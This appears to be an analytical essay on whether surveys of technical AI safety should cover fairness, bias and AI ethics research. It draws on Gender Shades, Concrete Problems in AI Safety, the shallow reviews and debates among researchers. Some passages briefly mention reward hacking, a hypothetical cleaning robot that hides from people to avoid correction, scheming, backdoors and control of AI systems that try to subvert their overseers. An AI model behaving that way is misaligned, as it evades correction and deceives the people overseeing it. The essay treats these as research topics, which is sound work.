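# Whether surveys of technical AI safety should include fairness, bias and AI ethics research

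## Field overviews and the two research communities they sort

AI safety is research that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its technical side studies how to train, test, look inside and supervise the systems themselves. Researchers disagree about which harms the name covers. Some reserve it for catastrophes, up to and including human extinction. Others would also count a hiring program that turns down qualified women. Anyone who surveys the field has to settle this at the start to decide which research to include.

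A field overview is any document that maps a research field. AI safety has several kinds. A systematic review selects papers using a stated search query and stated criteria, so that others can repeat the process. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review of 383 papers. A narrative survey relies on its authors' reading and judgement. The annual "shallow reviews" list the research agendas in technical AI safety. Textbooks determine what students learn first, and official reports summarise the evidence for governments.

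Reviewers writing a narrative survey usually know when they leave out a topic, but a search query can exclude one without anyone deciding to. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, 2020 to 2025, and identified 254 that deal with race. Only three of those abstracts describe the racial harm in safety terms. A reviewer who searched for safety terms would probably miss most of the others, even if they considered them relevant.

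Newcomers are least able to notice such a gap, since they read the overview to learn what the field contains. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) is a comparative history of AI safety and fair machine learning written with graduate students in mind, partly because those students go on to make decisions in industry and universities. Funders can use an overview to see which lines of work are short of people, but they won't consider a topic it omits, however neglected that topic is. Officials have the *International AI Safety Report*, which *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes as a review of AI risks for governance decisions.

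Researchers who measure the field also rely on overviews. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out to count safety and ethics papers at twelve conferences. They read the main surveys of each community, drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand, and kept only papers that matched at least one. If the surveys skipped a topic, it could easily end up without a keyword, and the count would then miss its papers unless they matched another term.

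### Gender Shades

Fairness research measures, explains or reduces differences in how AI systems treat groups of people, or in their error rates for those groups. A standard example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female.

Existing test sets were poorly suited to the job because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of another. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the share of women in their parliaments and the contrast in skin colour. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin type for each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with types I to III counted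 as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They ran the classifiers in April and May 2017 and broke down the mistakes by sex and skin type together.

| Share of faces misclassified (%) | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

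Using only the first column, a vendor could truthfully have advertised between 87.9 and 93.7 percent accuracy. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but more than 60 percent of each program's errors.

Image quality might have explained this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had comparable resolution and the widest spread of skin types. The pattern held, and every mistake that Microsoft's program made on that subset was on a darker-skinned woman. They could not determine why, because the companies disclosed nothing about their training data, and skin colour may be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data. They also tested only the labelling of sex, with two labels, and left the identification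 of individuals to later work. Still, the study has features that fairness researchers value, since it tests products already on sale, identifies who is affected by the errors, and reports a number that anyone can check.

### Concrete Problems and the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a founding document of research on catastrophic risk, but it uses an imaginary robot as its example, whereas *Gender Shades* reports experimental results. The group, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out problems that they thought were ready for experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes the paper as a taxonomy built on a survey of 170 papers, so it is also a field overview, and an influential one.

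Its subject is accidents. A designer has some objective in mind, builds a system for it, and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. Amodei and colleagues sort the causes by where in the process things went wrong, and illustrate each with a robot that cleans offices:

- The designer may write down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (a negative side effect), or it earns its reward for a mess-free room by switching off its own vision (reward hacking).
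- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, and nobody has time to rule on each object. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The robot may come to grief through what it has or has not learned. It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or it carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

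In one version of the reward-hacking case, the robot hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. This would be a nuisance in an office, but more serious if a far more capable system learned to avoid correction. That possibility connects the agenda to the older worry about losing control of AI, which Roytburg and Miller trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They link reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and scalable oversight to the question of how people could supervise a machine smarter than they are.

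Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and they called the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge. Catastrophic-risk research took a set of workable problems from them, but its forecast of catastrophe has to come from other sources.

Conference papers in the area still deal more with workable problems than with forecast ones. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers, of which 72 percent are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). Fourteen papers are on scheming and deception. The count probably understates how much work on deception exists, because it covers only main-track papers at ten conferences, and Silva and Oduro describe a community that grew up mainly outside universities.

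*Concrete Problems* discusses fairness in two places, which suggest different answers to whether it is part of AI safety. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turn to accidents as another class of problem. They add that public discussion often uses "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. On that usage, fairness is a worthwhile but separate field. But a list near the end, headed "Related Problems in Safety", includes fairness along with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The fairness entry consists of one question, how to make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate, and six references. The paper notes that many of the listed topics overlap with accidents and that a thorough overview of them is beyond its scope.

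"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) leaves fairness out of its five problems because Amodei and colleagues chose a different focus, which they stated openly. The paper doesn't quite say that fairness lies outside safety, and its definition of an accident doesn't exclude it. Amodei and colleagues list poorly curated training data among the causes of accidents, and they warn of systems that perform badly but confidently on inputs unlike those they trained on. A face classifier that fails on a third of darker-skinned women, against its designers' intentions, would seem to qualify as an accident.

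### Two communities and the quarrel of 2023

By then, fairness researchers were organising. Andrus and colleagues trace the field to data-mining researchers who had begun to worry about bias in the 2000s, and say it gained momentum from ProPublica's investigation of racial inequality in the software that American courts used in pretrial detention. Researchers met at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which grew into a conference. Andrus and colleagues date the conference to 2017, but its announcement (ACM FAccT, 2018) lists the first meeting for 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, with more than 450 people expected from computer science, the social sciences, law and policy. *Gender Shades* appeared in the conference's proceedings. The conference took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting. Another conference, on AI,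 Ethics, and Society (AIES), also began in 2018.

AI safety had no conference of its own as late as 2021, according to Andrus and colleagues. Its work took place in workshops at the big machine learning conferences, in talks at particular laboratories, and in research centres funded by philanthropists concerned about human extinction. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and from the overlapping rationalist community. The people who studied bias had different funders and a different style of argument, and were more likely to have read critical theory or the sociology of technology.

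The two groups fell out publicly in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but prominent ethics researchers replied that it ignored harms already under way. The commentary *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) attributes the disagreement mainly to different estimates of how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People who put the chance near zero will think money and attention are going to a fantasy, while those who think it substantial will feel that their colleagues refuse to look at the risk. Blunt manners made the dispute worse. The commentary relays anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked why people there dismissed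 the risk, in a way that made their hosts feel interrogated.

Roytburg and Miller read the same episode more hopefully, citing broad support for the moratorium as evidence that both communities object to unchecked AI development. Critics' response to the letter is hard to reconcile with that reading, though the two communities may well share the objection. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the wider research community as "highly fractured" in 2023. It also notes that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values or intentions, sometimes counts as part of safety, sometimes as part of ethics, and sometimes as a third camp, which makes the field harder to map.

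The division into two camps is a simplification. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* treats its own portraits of the camps as stereotypes and points to many people whose combination of views fits neither. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in 2026, they used four categories: 32 respondents were technical, 26 sociotechnical (people who study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance and 10 normative. They recruited mainly through a conference designed to mix the communities, so these numbers are weak evidence of the proportions elsewhere.

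### Three definitions of AI safety

Overviews draw their boundary according to one of three ideas of what AI safety is.

- On the **catastrophic-risk definition**, AI safety is research against catastrophic harm, mainly from future or highly capable systems.
- On the **all-harms definition**, AI safety is any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems.
- On the **engineering definition**, AI safety is safety engineering applied to AI, continuous with safety work in aviation, medicine and software.

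The choice of definition changes what a survey finds. Silva and Oduro used a version of the catastrophic-risk definition and compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences. The two studies agreed closely on which papers were ethics but disagreed on which were safety, a category in which Roytburg and Miller had also included work on robustness and explainability.

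Fairness research is only part of AI ethics research, which also covers accountability, transparency, privacy, labour and power. Surveys often include fairness but omit the other topics. In Silva and Oduro's count of 4,226 ethics papers, fairness and discrimination make up 42.1 percent, privacy and surveillance 23.1 percent, and work on values, misinformation, copyright and wider social effects 17.1 percent. The rest covers accountability, participation, law and auditing. These figures depend on a language model that assigned each paper one main topic based on its title and abstract, so a paper on both privacy and discrimination was counted under only one topic.

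Ethics researchers have complained that fairness takes up too much room in their field. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that quantitative work on fairness had crowded out discussion of AI policy and governance. Such work is also the easiest for a technical survey to include, since it comes with metrics and algorithms. By Silva and Oduro's figures, a survey of technical AI safety that added a chapter on bias would cover rather less than half of AI ethics, and would still omit the 58 papers they found on labour and data work.

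## Overviews that leave fairness out, and why

Many overviews of technical AI safety have no chapter on bias. Some never mention the subject. Others state a scope that excludes it, usually by covering only future or general-purpose systems, and a few mention fairness but leave it to another discipline. Newcomers who read an overview that never mentions bias have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. If the overview states its scope, they can work out what to look for elsewhere, and if it names the other discipline, they also know where to look.

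### The annual shallow reviews

The shallow reviews, which began in 2023, are the closest thing technical AI safety has to a directory. Their compilers divide the field into research agendas, describe each in a sentence or two, and link to the year's papers and posts. They call the reviews shallow because they do not specialise in most of these agendas and spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. For the edition covering the year to 30 November 2025, they collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700.

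The compilers' search already favours work described as alignment. They went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for safety researchers) and a year of Twitter. This search was unlikely to find a paper on biased lending software that never uses the word "alignment". The compilers ask readers to report omissions, but the readers are mostly from the same community, and several who wrote in about the 2024 edition wanted their own alignment projects added or described better.

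The 2023 edition opened without a definition of safety. In 2024 the compilers acknowledged that the term has many meanings and said they were looking for work meant to prevent "very competent cognitive systems" from having large unintended effects on the world. In 2025 they changed this to technical work meant to prevent *future* systems from having large unintended *negative* effects.

Suppose a hiring program turns down qualified women at thousands of companies. The effect is unintended, negative and arguably large, but the program is ruled out because it already exists and isn't very competent. Yet much of the research in the 2025 edition is also on existing models, and one branch of the classification is about understanding and controlling how current models behave. That research qualifies because the researchers hope it will carry over to later systems. In effect, the compilers select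 by researchers' aims, so two teams could publish the same method for tracing a fault back to the training data, and in principle only one of them would be included.

The 2025 compilers admit that they leave out a lot of relevant work, such as work on misuse, policy, strategy, society's resilience to AI failures, AI rights, general capability tests, standards and legislation. They don't list fairness among these examples. They may have thought it too obviously outside the field to mention, or they may not have thought of it. The 2024 compilers said their criterion was "vibes", meaning whether work seemed relevant to them. That is normal for a narrative survey, but it doesn't give outsiders a rule they can dispute.

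Two entries in the 2025 edition come close to the subject. One, "Aligned to who?", collects nine outputs on technical ways to respect the variety of human values, cultures and communities when aligning AI to "humanity". Ethics researchers ask much the same question. The other is on data attribution, or working out which training examples gave a model a particular property. The compilers list bias as one such property, alongside misalignment and factual error, treating all three as faults that a good tool should find. Neither description mentions unequal treatment of groups.

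### Stated scopes and missing respondents

The title of Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) limits its scope to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The review covers how to think about such a system, when it might arrive, what problems it raises, designs that might make it safe, and public policy. No section heading mentions fairness, and few readers would expect a review of AGI safety to cover topics such as bias in face classifiers.

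The scope of a more recent overview is less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and leaves out AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Leaving out narrow systems also excludes the products that made fairness research famous, such as face classifiers and the software courts used in pretrial detention. It does not exclude a chatbot that gives worse answers to some groups than to others, because a chatbot is a general-purpose system.

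Casper and Mindermann also look beyond catastrophes. Their seven policy areas include sexual abuse images made with AI and harm to users' mental health, and they cite suicides in which chatbots played a part. They also ask for safety benchmarks in many languages, which is close to a fairness concern. Discrimination is not one of the seven areas and does not appear in any section heading. This may be because Casper and Mindermann were updating a 2025 version to reflect the past year's changes, such as a steep rise in "nudification" incidents, and that method favours new problems over old ones. They can't have left discrimination out for being a present-day harm, since several of the areas they include are present-day harms too.

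An overview can also lose fairness after its designers have included it. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, listed six sub-areas of fairness research, including detecting bias, reconciling rival definitions of fairness, and fairness across languages and cultures. It asked respondents to rate the importance and tractability of each sub-area, and dropped any that received two or fewer ratings on either measure. This removed all six fairness sub-areas, all four on accountability, and all four on the safety of systems other than language models, most likely because few respondents knew these subjects well enough to rate them. An appendix lists the dropped sub-areas, but a funder who reads only the ranking could easily mistake the absence of fairness for a low rating from experts.

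### Leaving fairness to another discipline

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) discuss the relation between safety, which they define as preventing harm that a system does to the world around it, and security, which is protecting the system from attackers. They leave out the "distinct communities" that work on fairness, privacy and other harms, but they write that risk management should also draw on those communities, and they refer the reader to Raji and Dobbe's critique of *Concrete Problems*.

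They add that this other work may be necessary for meeting safety objectives, and elsewhere in the paper they treat it that way. Their examples of harms that safety is meant to prevent include self-driving cars hitting pedestrians, models perpetuating bias, and rogue AI. They also include fairness towards minority groups under alignment. So they count discrimination as a safety harm but place the people who study it in a different community. This is consistent if "safety" names a goal that several disciplines contribute to. A survey of "AI safety research" could then cover everything that serves the goal or only what one community publishes, and its author should tell the reader which.

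Roytburg and Miller's rules for sorting papers put bias and fairness under ethics, and alignment, robustness and interpretability under safety. Their example of a safety paper presents a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content, and their example of an ethics paper analyzes how hiring algorithms perpetuate gender bias. A paper presenting a new method for making language models less likely to generate sexist content resembles both examples, but the rules allow only one label per paper.

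Nothing in the research requires overviews to leave fairness out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorts safety and reliability papers into eight clusters, one of which is "Ethics and Bias". It defines safety research as work that reduces or identifies harms at any point in a model's life.

### Christiano's argument

The best technical reason for leaving fairness out is that preventing a catastrophe is a different problem. Paul Christiano (2022) makes a similar argument about alignment in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, though he does not discuss fairness. He defines alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. He works on it mainly because he thinks AI could otherwise cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, a risk he puts at 10 to 20 percent.

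Companies also use the same techniques to make chatbots inoffensive, and Christiano worried that people who find such chatbots annoying would turn against alignment itself. If researchers solve alignment, he wrote, developers will be able to decide whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on politics, customers will choose the systems they like, and legislators will set limits. As an alignment researcher, he takes no side in those decisions and argues only that nobody should build or deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

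His argument also applies to discrimination. A lender might want a program that rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and a perfectly aligned program would do so, which means that solving alignment would not end discrimination. A country could also remove all bias from its courts' software and still not know how to control a machine much smarter than people. The two literatures are partly separate too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found subjects such as algorithmic management in the workplace and the gap between actual and perceived fairness almost only in ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) only in safety papers.

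This is a good reason to leave fairness out of a survey of alignment, but there are two problems with using it to place fairness outside *safety*. First, much discrimination is unintended. Christiano calls existing systems misaligned because they often do things their designers did not want, which would cover the face classifiers in *Gender Shades*. Only deliberate or indifferent discrimination falls clearly outside alignment as he defines it. Second, his definition also leaves out things that nearly everyone counts as safety. An aligned system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is doing what its user wants, and such misuse is among the main concerns in the Singapore Consensus.

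Christiano's title caused some of the confusion. A commenter took it to mean that alignment has nothing to do with present-day problems, and suggested saying instead that alignment is distinct from how people use it in the near term. On that reading, the argument separates a technique from its uses and has little to do with when a harm happens or how large it is.

Another commenter doubted that even this separation is clean. If only a few companies can afford to train the best models, a technique that makes models obey their designers gives those companies a great deal of power, and the public might reasonably object to the technique as well as to the companies. Christiano replied that he could not see how a technique could serve the values of all humanity but be useless to a part of it. He thought that people who dislike the effects of AI should oppose the bad applications or the development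 of AI altogether. Many ethics researchers would say that they have always studied who controls the system, but they could still accept that the technique deserves its own survey.

### Casper's reply and the overlap

Stephen Casper, who later became one of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, responded in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, which he called a reply but not an objection. He listed bias, fairness and justice among the near-term applications and said that harms short of extinction are AI safety issues in their own right. He also expected practical benefits from laws against discriminatory AI, which would establish definitions of harm and routes to compensation, and create bureaucracy that might slow the release of more dangerous systems.

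A commenter accepted these points but did not think they supported the title. Some questions, such as how to detect a model that deceives its trainers, arise only for people who try to imagine how future systems might go wrong, and the commenter doubted that anyone would work on them without a separate field. Casper agreed, explaining that he had meant "disjoint" by "separate" and pictured the two fields as overlapping circles.

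The overlap between safety and fairness research causes problems for a survey that covers only one of them. Silva and Oduro found papers reporting that some safety methods harm some of the people they are supposed to protect, especially speakers of African American English. These methods include removing toxic language from a model's output, classifying hate speech, and alignment training. The findings were presented and published as ethics research, so a survey of alignment training that skips the fairness literature will miss evidence on how well the training works. This omission is a flaw even in a survey concerned only with technique.

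### Venues and surveys of its own

A survey writer with limited time can argue that fairness is already covered well elsewhere. It has the FAccT and AIES conferences, and surveys by people who know the subject better than an alignment researcher would. A superficial chapter on bias in a safety survey might be worse than none, because readers could mistake it for an adequate summary.

The claim about venues is only partly true. According to Silva and Oduro, 65.8 percent of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, as did 97.1 percent of safety papers. The share of ethics papers at FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference on equity and access fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25. Someone surveying safety research in the general proceedings therefore has to skip fairness papers to leave them out. A reader who looks for the missing papers at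 the ethics conferences will find about a third of them. These percentages are for ethics research as a whole, so the split for fairness alone may differ.

Even so, surveyors can reasonably leave out a subject that others cover, provided they tell readers where to find it. Qi and colleagues do this, but the work they point to is a critique of how the field frames safety, so it is not much help for learning the fairness literature. The 2024 shallow review omits policy and governance and refers readers to other reviews for them.

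A problem can belong to AI safety even if another field already works on it. Computer security is older than AI safety and has its own conferences, funders and ways of thinking, as Qi and colleagues describe. They report that the US National Science Foundation excluded defence against attackers from a grant programme on safe learning systems, but also note that safety researchers have claimed many security problems for their field, for example in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Casper and Mindermann put cyber misuse first among their policy areas. Safety surveyors evidently include problems that an established field already studies when they think those problems belong to safety.

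### What a survey is for

A survey has to leave some things out to serve its purpose. The 2023 shallow review starts from the premise that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing how they are allocated now. An earlier series of annual reviews, by a writer who goes by Larks, was meant mainly to direct donations. The shallow reviews are also meant to help new researchers find out what they could work on and whom to ask. None of these purposes requires a chapter on bias if the readers have already decided to work on the risk from future systems.

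Christiano applied the same logic to funding. *AI alignment topics*, which describes what he wanted to fund, limits the grants to existential risk from AI's irreversible unintended effects on society's path. It excludes work on AI's short-term problems and on cases in which AI interacts with other technologies that pose an existential risk. The second exclusion seems to cover AI-assisted biological weapons, but few people would infer from the scope of one fund that preventing those is not AI safety. When he replied to Casper, he agreed with most of the post and called some near-term uses of alignment plausible top priorities for altruists. He still wanted to be clear about his own aims, because he thought clear aims make for better research and he did not want to mislead anyone about his priorities.

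Other surveys also set their scope to suit a particular purpose. The 2025 shallow review leaves out misuse, and the Singapore Consensus leaves out self-driving cars, although a self-driving car that runs someone over is clearly a safety failure. A purpose can justify almost any boundary for a given survey, so it doesn't determine what the field contains.

The argument from a survey's purpose is often combined with one from neglectedness. Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, their tractability and how few people already work on them, because they think an extra researcher achieves more where there are few. One of Casper's commenters cited these criteria to explain why near-term problems rank lower. On this view, if ethics already has plenty of researchers, a survey meant to steer people and money should direct them to the field with fewer.

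That was a fair description of the major conferences in 2020, when Silva and Oduro counted 34 papers on safety and 318 on ethics. By 2025 safety had overtaken ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213, and at the general conferences the gap was wider, 1,255 to 836. Paper counts are a rough measure of attention, and funding may be divided differently, but safety as a whole no longer looks neglected next to ethics.

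The narrower claim that few papers address the problems closest to the catastrophic scenarios is better supported. Of 2,182 safety papers over the six years, only 28 were on scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (getting useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers). Only two of the 28 are on control, although the 2025 shallow review, which also covers work outside conferences, lists 22 outputs on it from a single year. Even so, anyone who wants to steer researchers towards control can reasonably argue that too few people work on it.

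The neglectedness argument also favours parts of AI ethics. Silva and Oduro found 27 papers on surveillance and policing and 18 on anti-discrimination and rights law, so these subjects are as scarce at the conferences as the catastrophic ones. A funder who went by neglectedness alone would have to consider them too. A funder who leaves them out is judging that they matter less, and should defend that judgement directly. Neglectedness can also only decide where the next researcher should go, not which subjects belong to a field. Cancer research is still medicine even though many people work on it. One participant in the discussion of Casper's post made a similar distinction between thinking that effective altruists should not put their next effort into a cause and thinking that the cause does not matter.

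### What happens to the word

Some safety researchers fear that "AI safety" will come to mean every objection to AI, and will then no longer help anyone find the people who work on loss of control. According to the editorial in the 2023 shallow review, the field had already had to half-abandon the term because of "motivated semantic creep". In an example of how this might happen, one of Christiano's commenters believed that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics, and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Christiano replied that most people in alignment cared more about the long-term risks, and that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness mattered more than political correctness.

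One of Casper's commenters raised a tactical version of this worry, arguing that the engineers who build AI regard many people who work on bias as scolds, and that researchers on existential risk would have more influence if they kept their distance from them. Casper disagreed, saying it was overwhelmingly clear from experience that the field had made enemies by dismissing near-term work. He cited recent conversations with people who had felt dismissed, while the commenter offered no evidence. In any case, reputation would be a strange basis for deciding what a survey covers, since its readers want to know what research exists.

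A broad label can also hide omissions. Qi and colleagues searched one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five in a passage about attacks on the model. A reader might assume from the frequent mentions of safety that the report covers security too. Fairness researchers have reason to worry about the same problem, since a field that officially covers all harms could continue to study only a few of them.

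But researchers on catastrophic risk can replace the vague word with a more exact one. Everitt and colleagues wrote "AGI safety", the 2025 shallow review gives its focus as "technical AGI safety", and Casper writes of "existential AI safety". Christiano said in 2018 that he did not much mind whether his problem was called "alignment", so long as some term set it apart from other problems. A survey can use such a term without claiming the broadest one available. The argument from dilution supports careful titles, but it does not justify reserving the general term for catastrophic risk, because researchers in fairness or aviation-style engineering could make the same complaint about the other fields.

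Using the general term in a narrow sense also causes problems when the readers are officials. Qi and colleagues give the example of academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume the term includes security, while the policymakers who write the rules use a definition that excludes it. Discrimination could be left out in the same way, and in company policy it may already have been. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that state which model capabilities or risks would require them to add safeguards or stop. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. The two exceptions they name are Nvidia's framework, which sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary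 use.

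## The case for counting every harm from AI as safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the all-harms definition at length. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't matter, so a project on biased hiring software qualifies on the same terms as one on human extinction.

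Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's papers, which projects get funded, and which experts governments consult. They write about the discipline as a whole and say little about surveys, but anyone who surveys the field helps set its boundaries.

### The definition people give and the one they use

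A community can define a word one way and apply it another. A journal's editors may announce that they publish all good philosophy, for instance, but reject everything written outside one tradition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this difference using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's terms. The *manifest* concept is the one people believe they are using, and the *operative* concept is the one they actually use to sort cases. They argue that the manifest concept of AI safety is something like the all-harms definition, but that a narrower one is often operative.

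As evidence of the manifest concept, they quote Amodei and colleagues on "unintended and harmful behavior", the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), the US AI Safety Institute, and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia article describes a field that prevents accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. None of these sources sets a minimum size for the harm, although the institute's statement covers only the risks of "advanced AI", which is closer to the narrower view.

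The same Wikipedia article also calls the field particularly concerned with existential risk, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the same narrowing elsewhere. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* emphasizes long-term and long-tail risks. A 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues presents "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced systems will threaten human survival or permanently disempower people. Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the safety community that same year, reported that its members are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

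Apart from that last study, this evidence consists mostly of further definitions and mission statements. It shows that researchers say they use two concepts, but it is weaker evidence of how they sort cases. What researchers do with actual papers is better evidence for the claim. For example, Silva and Oduro found that papers about race rarely describe the harm in safety terms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object if researchers on catastrophic risk switched to a more exact name such as "AGI safety". They read that phrase as another label for the same field, and they say their arguments apply to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But a survey of AGI safety could cover one part of the broad field they want without splitting it, just as a survey of heart disease doesn't divide cardiology from medicine. Their objection would properly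 apply once the conferences, funders and laboratory teams separated as well.

### What ties the field together

Because the mismatch between the two concepts does not show which is better, Harding and Kirk-Giannini turn to conceptual engineering, a philosophical method for working out which concept would best serve people's purposes. They want a concept of AI safety to explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

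One AI safety researcher may be a philosopher who asks whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power. Another may work on anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a system was built to handle. They share no method and hardly any literature. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they are united by the aim of preventing harm from AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophic-risk definition explains the grouping less well because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Research on interpretability, on training models with human preferences, or on resistance to hostile inputs has no special connection with catastrophes, so requiring one would arbitrarily exclude much of what everyone regards as AI safety. They reject the engineering definition because it would leave out theoretical work such as the philosopher's. They conclude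 that any narrower definition than theirs would hide connections between research programmes, and any wider one would include projects with no common aim.

Someone who defines AI safety in terms of catastrophic risk can still count most of the central programmes as safety by classifying research according to the researchers' aims, as the shallow reviews do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, in practice, only people who already accept the catastrophic view frame their experiments around future systems, so the rule works as gatekeeping.

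Their own definition has a milder form of the same problem, because it also depends on a project's aim. Read literally, it would include a team that traces how a model represents gender in order to reduce bias, but exclude a team that does the same work out of curiosity. This test is easier to pass, because almost anyone who studies AI can name a harm their work might help prevent. It also gives someone writing a survey little help in deciding what to leave out.

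### Three imaginary communities

For the second task, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of organising the people who work on AI safety. In the first, the community ranks projects by how much they are likely to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult experts on the same basis. In the second, the ranking counts only reductions in catastrophic harm from future systems. In the third, any harm counts, but the project must use recognisable engineering methods.

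Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a research community that counts every harm from AI as a safety problem to do best, because it has no reason to pass over a good project. A community with a narrower concept of safety would automatically give low priority to a cheap and effective remedy for a present harm, and would exclude people who understand present harms from policy discussions. They think this would also make the community worse at preventing catastrophes, because researchers can test their ideas more easily on existing systems, and people with wider knowledge of how AI affects society might contribute insights about the largest risks. They add that a narrow concept would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

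In reply to the objection that a broad community would neglect catastrophes, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on them would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects by merit would still put this work first if it reduces harm more than the alternatives do. They suspect that it doesn't, which would make the narrow community less safe than the broad one, but they give no estimate to support this. Christiano would presumably expect the merit ranking to favour his own kind of work, and the definition of safety can't settle that disagreement.

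Much of the conclusion also follows from how the comparison is set up. The first community is assumed to rank projects by merit while the other two work under a restriction, so it would be surprising if the first did worse. A real community that adopted the broad definition might still fund its friends, follow fashion, or study whatever is easiest to measure. The definition wouldn't by itself make people good at comparing a biased lending program with a small chance of extinction.

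The community that studies only catastrophes exists alongside others that study fairness, privacy and labour, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini also compare the communities as if each were the only one working on harm from AI. A hospital can divide its budget sensibly between cardiology and oncology without merging the departments, as long as someone considers the needs of both. The case for the broad definition is therefore strongest where nobody considers all the harms from AI together. If a government asks for "AI safety" advice and hears only from people who work on catastrophes, the narrow meaning causes a real problem, which the existence of a fairness conference does not reduce.

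Counting every harm from AI as safety may also have political drawbacks. According to the LessWrong post *Alignment and safety part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. The writer adds that early safety work on racial and gender bias in language models made this easier. This is one writer's reading of recent politics, but the effect, if real, would matter to Harding and Kirk-Giannini because they judge a concept partly by whether it reduces harm. If a broad concept of safety made regulation harder to pass, that would count against it even if it described the field more accurately.

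### What the definition leaves out

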